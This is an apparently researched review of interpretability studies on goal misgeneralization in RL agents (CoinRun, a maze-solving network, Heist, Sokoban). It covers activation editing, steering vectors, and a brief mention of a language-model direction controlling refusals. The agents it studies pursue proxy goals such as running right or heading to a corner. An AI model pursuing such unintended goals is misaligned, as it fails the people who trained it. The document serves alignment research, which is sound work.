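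An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than the estimate for an invisible one. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on them, and the paper's statement that the agent generally ignores it "completely" is a little too strong.

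Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original result and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

Such exceptions are easy to add when the designer knows which two things to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a way to find them automatically. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so an agent loses little by failing on rare levels. The method instead minimizes the agent's worst-case expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. Levels where the wrong goal fails have high regret, so training concentrates on them. The paper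 proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on average reward but not on worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard randomization, although they didn't always find a policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

### Good news that the agent ran past

Langosco, Koch and their co-workers also ran the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published in 2020. It too ignored the moved coin, reaching it only by accident, even though the 2020 interface had shown the coin raising the agent's estimate of future reward.

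Both findings can be true because the interface explained the critic's value, and the critic does not choose the actions. In a normal level, a visible coin means the agent is about to succeed, so a critic can use it to make a better prediction. The actor can reach the coin by running right and avoiding obstacles, whether or not its actions depend on seeing it.

Training also does little to determine how the network divides the value between the coin and its surroundings. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, as Hilton and colleagues had pointed out in 2020. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its predictions in normal levels would be about the same. A positive attribution to the coin in those levels is therefore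 a poor guide to what the network will do when the coin appears alone.

When Langosco, Koch and their co-workers applied the 2020 tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the agent's value estimate. The analysis also no longer produced a single clear coin feature. Several features responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group considered these results inconclusive.

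In a reply, Hilton accepted that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but he questioned this comparison. The 2020 agent had learned on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the newer version, which lacks the grey speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The group had also used the modified levels both to select the features and to measure their attributions. The old coin feature might therefore still have contributed to the value, but too weakly for the factorization to select it. He suggested selecting the features on normal levels and measuring their attributions on the modified ones. If the coin feature did contribute less on the modified levels, he also suggested checking whether it was less active or whether the later layers gave it less weight. He thought both were probably true.

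### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

In their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues tested their own agent more directly. They compared the critic's average value for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers cautioned that the coin might still matter somewhat. The value comparison is better evidence than the maps because it tests the effect of the coin itself.

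They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The researchers concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

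This is not very surprising, because the two parts do different things. The critic predicts how close the reward is, and the wall is a large, reliable sign of that. The actor only has to choose an action, and moving right nearly always works. Levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it had probably had little practice at stopping by a wall or turning back to one. The experiment shows that the actor doesn't try to stay at the wall, but moving right could be either a habit or a goal.

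Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent's network represents the coin. They trained a second policy, on levels with moved coins, to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. When this policy received the game image, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. When it received only the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one. This version seemed to call the expert near ledges, which worked well because many of the coins were on ledges.

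Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. That may be true of the layer they tested, but the policy could instead have ignored information about the coin because ledges were a good enough guide. The coin feature from 2020 was in a much earlier layer of a different network. A network could detect coins in an early layer, use them slightly in its value estimate and retain almost no information about them by the time it chooses an action.

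In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda asks whether researchers could build on the 2020 techniques to predict the misgeneralization. Weight editing looks like a good place to start. Hilton and colleagues removed the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, and they could have removed the coin feature in the same way. If the agent had finished just as many levels without it, they would have had reason to suspect that the coin was not guiding its moves, and to try putting the coin somewhere else.

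## Finding and changing the goals of a maze-solving network, 2023

Researchers had inferred the CoinRun agent's goal mostly from where it ran. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network and tried to change that goal without retraining the network. They took the network from Langosco and colleagues, who had also demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a game where a mouse searches a maze for cheese.

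Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, placing the cheese always in the top-right corner for the first, anywhere in the top-right 2-by-2 area for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. The first network went to the corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Networks trained with larger areas found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere, but they still used its usual location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

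Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 area. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 random mazes. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or leaves it in place. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally settles somewhere else.

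This mixture is harder to explain than the CoinRun result. In training, running to the end of a CoinRun level always earned the reward, but going to the top-right area of a maze did not, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. The team first described the work in a March 2023 forum post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the comments, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, argued that the network had learned several goals, each more active in some situations than in others. This idea, which he and others call shard theory, had motivated the project.

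### Cheese or corner

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and split at what is called the decision square. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the training area, which left 5,239.

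The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4% on mazes held back from the fitting:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
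- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger, so its choice depended at least partly on the maze.

The third distance is the surprising one, because walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, but the evidence for this is thin. Dropping the third distance lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and it is strongly correlated with the number of steps. Mini and colleagues describe the sign of its effect as stable, but their tables give a negative coefficient in the regression with three distances and a positive one in a regression with six. The coefficient was zero or positive in four of the 13 networks they checked. There is much better evidence for the effect of the distance from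 the cheese to the corner. Dropping that distance lowers accuracy to 75.9%, and its coefficient was clearly negative in all 13 networks.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 such channels by eye.

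To test whether these channels carry only the cheese's location, the researchers used activation resampling. They recorded the 11 channels' activations on one maze and inserted them while the network was processing another. If the channels carry only the location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even though the walls are different. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other place.

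They checked whether the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 200 mazes. They also measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels swapped and effect measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels: likeliest action changes at the decision square | 11% | 40% (always a different place) |
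| 11 cheese channels: average change in action probabilities | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels: average change in action probabilities | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour largely through the cheese's location. Even a perfect location signal would not reach 100% in the right-hand column, because the new location may lie along the same branch of the maze or so far from the corner that the mouse ignores it.

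The other rows are less impressive. Moving the cheese increases the average change by less than half, and swapping the cheese channels has more effect than swapping random ones even when the cheese hasn't moved. In the March 2023 post, Turner called these figures a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested that they had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, a real risk when choosing channels by eye. The average also includes many squares where the cheese makes no difference to the best move, so it probably understates the channels' importance at the decision square. But the 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information.

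### Changing a single activation

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's activations to +5.5, at the grid position matching their chosen target, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went towards the target and ignored the real cheese. Unlike the 2020 edits to the CoinRun agent, this edit did not change the network's weights and could send the agent to a chosen place.

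The edits worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner, and success declined with distance from that route. Asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would work around 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right, but he had not measured this. The researchers had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.

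To compare edits, they removed the cheese and scored how readily the mouse would take the direct route to each square. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves along that route:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose a route has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The chance that the mouse walks the whole route without a wrong move is their product, about 0.22, and the fourth root of this is about 0.68. Taking the root lets the researchers compare short and long routes, because a route with the same probability at every step gets the same score whatever its length.

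In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These scores are not the percentage of runs in which the mouse reached its target. A ten-step route scores 0.71 if the mouse has a 0.95 probability of taking each of nine steps and a 0.05 probability of taking the other, but the mouse would follow that route directly only 3% of the time. Squares on the way to the corner also score well without any edit.

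Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. That is likely, but the edits are also crude. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations across each channel, which one large number may imitate poorly.

### Steering vectors

The team's other method was to combine activations from different runs of the network. Write Activ(m, c, s) for the layer's activations in maze m with cheese at c and the mouse at its starting square s. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes:

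cheese vector = Activ(m, c, s) − Activ(m, no cheese, s)

The researchers then added a multiple α of this vector to the activations at every later step in the maze:

new activations = activations + α × cheese vector

Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. Suppose a toy network has two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The vector is then (1, 1). If the activations later become (2, 5), subtracting the vector changes them to (1, 4). At the starting square, subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The method is only really tested once the mouse moves, because the activations then change while the vector stays the same.

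Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse move somewhat incoherently, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

Turner described a second vector in a follow-up post. He opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of the maze, giving a modified maze m′, and subtracted the original activations from the new ones:

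top-right vector = Activ(m′, c, s) − Activ(m, c, s)

The paper's main text gives this subtraction in the reverse order, but its appendix agrees with Turner's version. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. In the mazes shown, adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked, more clearly in some than in others, in the other networks Turner tried, except the one trained with cheese only in the corner square. That network's mouse had never detoured to reach cheese.

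Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner. Both of these reverse operations should have worked if the vectors set the strength of each goal.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the network. Adding the vector would then do nothing, because the network can already detect the cheese. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found that it transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector should also have the same effect as removing the cheese. The mouse behaved almost identically in the two cases in many mazes, but differently in a few. These results suggest that the vector works mostly by hiding the cheese.

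One reader of the March 2023 post made the same point, noting that subtracting at the level of pixels would just erase the cheese from the picture. Subtracting in later layers should have a similar effect while the network is still decoding the image. The reader suggested trying the subtraction at each layer, because the network might start planning its moves at the layer where the subtraction stopped working.

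The top-right vector may have a similar explanation, since it comes from a change to the walls. It may signal to the later layers that a path to the corner is open. Mini and colleagues suggested instead that it raises the priority of going there. Top-right vectors often transferred to mazes with different walls, which fits a general attraction to the corner somewhat better. However, vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of larger ones.

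The team steered the language model GPT-2 in the same way later in 2023. Researchers now commonly build steering vectors from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. One well-known direction affects whether a model refuses requests.

### A belief or a motivation

Mini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained policy network. A commenter on the March 2023 post asked why they treated channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might just encode where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about its location, and channel 55 changes just as such a belief would. An agent with a false belief about the location would also go to the wrong place, even if its goal had not changed.

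The authors replied that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each could be the input to a separate cheese-seeking mechanism. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. They also replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, and that part includes the location signal.

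The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simple parts but thought the distinction mattered for control. A more capable agent makes complicated plans, so changing one of its beliefs might not reliably produce the desired behaviour, but changing its values might. In reply, the authors' side agreed that redirecting a highly advanced AI this way was probably impractical, and said the main aim was to understand how training produces motivations.

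The experiments fit the commenter's description of channel 55 better. Every successful edit to the channel changed where the mouse went to look for cheese, and none made it seek something else. The authors' broader definition is reasonable, but it counts a location signal as part of a goal simply because the network uses it to choose where to go. How the network weighs the cheese against the corner would explain the misgeneralization, but the study did not find the part of the network that does this.

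### Looking for the source of the wrong turn

In July 2023, another researcher looked for that part in the last convolutional layer of the same network. By comparing mazes that differed by one wall, the researcher found channels that seemed to represent directions. For instance, channel 121 was reliably high when the route to the cheese led up, as long as the cheese was in the training area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel was often high because the route to the *corner* led up, and the mouse still went up about 95% of the time.

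The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not why, since removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. It remained unclear why the channel responds to the corner. One guess was that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese, and never fully lost the first habit.

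Later experiments make this guess more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them with one target first and then another. They let each trained agent choose between pairs of objects, including many it had never seen. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would favour in 89.7% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly consistent. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. But Brown and Young switched the target deliberately, whereas the 2023 network had the same task throughout.

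Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent responds to evidently depends on details of the objects and the training.

### Agents with several targets

The maze network had one kind of target, which may be why it had channels dedicated to the cheese. In the University of Cape Town thesis on Heist, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem. The thesis also tested how its agent chose between these objects. The game normally requires the keys in the order blue, green, red. With the locks removed and each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time,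 and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross reliably sent the agent into the fourth, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't account for the red key, and the large shifts may work by putting the network into states it never reaches in normal play.

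*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a mostly negative result from Craftax, a survival game with many possible tasks. The author trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to identify what the agent was pursuing. These probes did no better than probes that read the game observation directly, and steering the agent with their vectors failed. The author did change the agent's behavior by retraining copies of it on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's 5 million weights into the original. The original then did the task about as well as the retrained copy. The author interpreted this as strengthening particular reflexes, because there was no sign of a general goal that could be redirected to any task.

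### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push, so looking ahead is valuable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent with memory that runs its layers three times before each move. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

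To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with about 30% for vectors from untrained probes. They got it to push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for the untrained probes' vectors.

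In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of another agent of the same design without probes. In some channels, a high value on a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. The network's filters extend these paths one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles travel back along a path and erase it. Wiping the stored contents of 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because wiping a random 37 of the path channels cut the share by 41.3%.

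These channels are closer to an intention than channel 55, because they encode what the agent is about to do rather than where something is. Taufeeque and colleagues go further, calling the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence about the goal is more limited, since the edits changed the agent's moves and routes while the task of getting boxes onto targets stayed the same.
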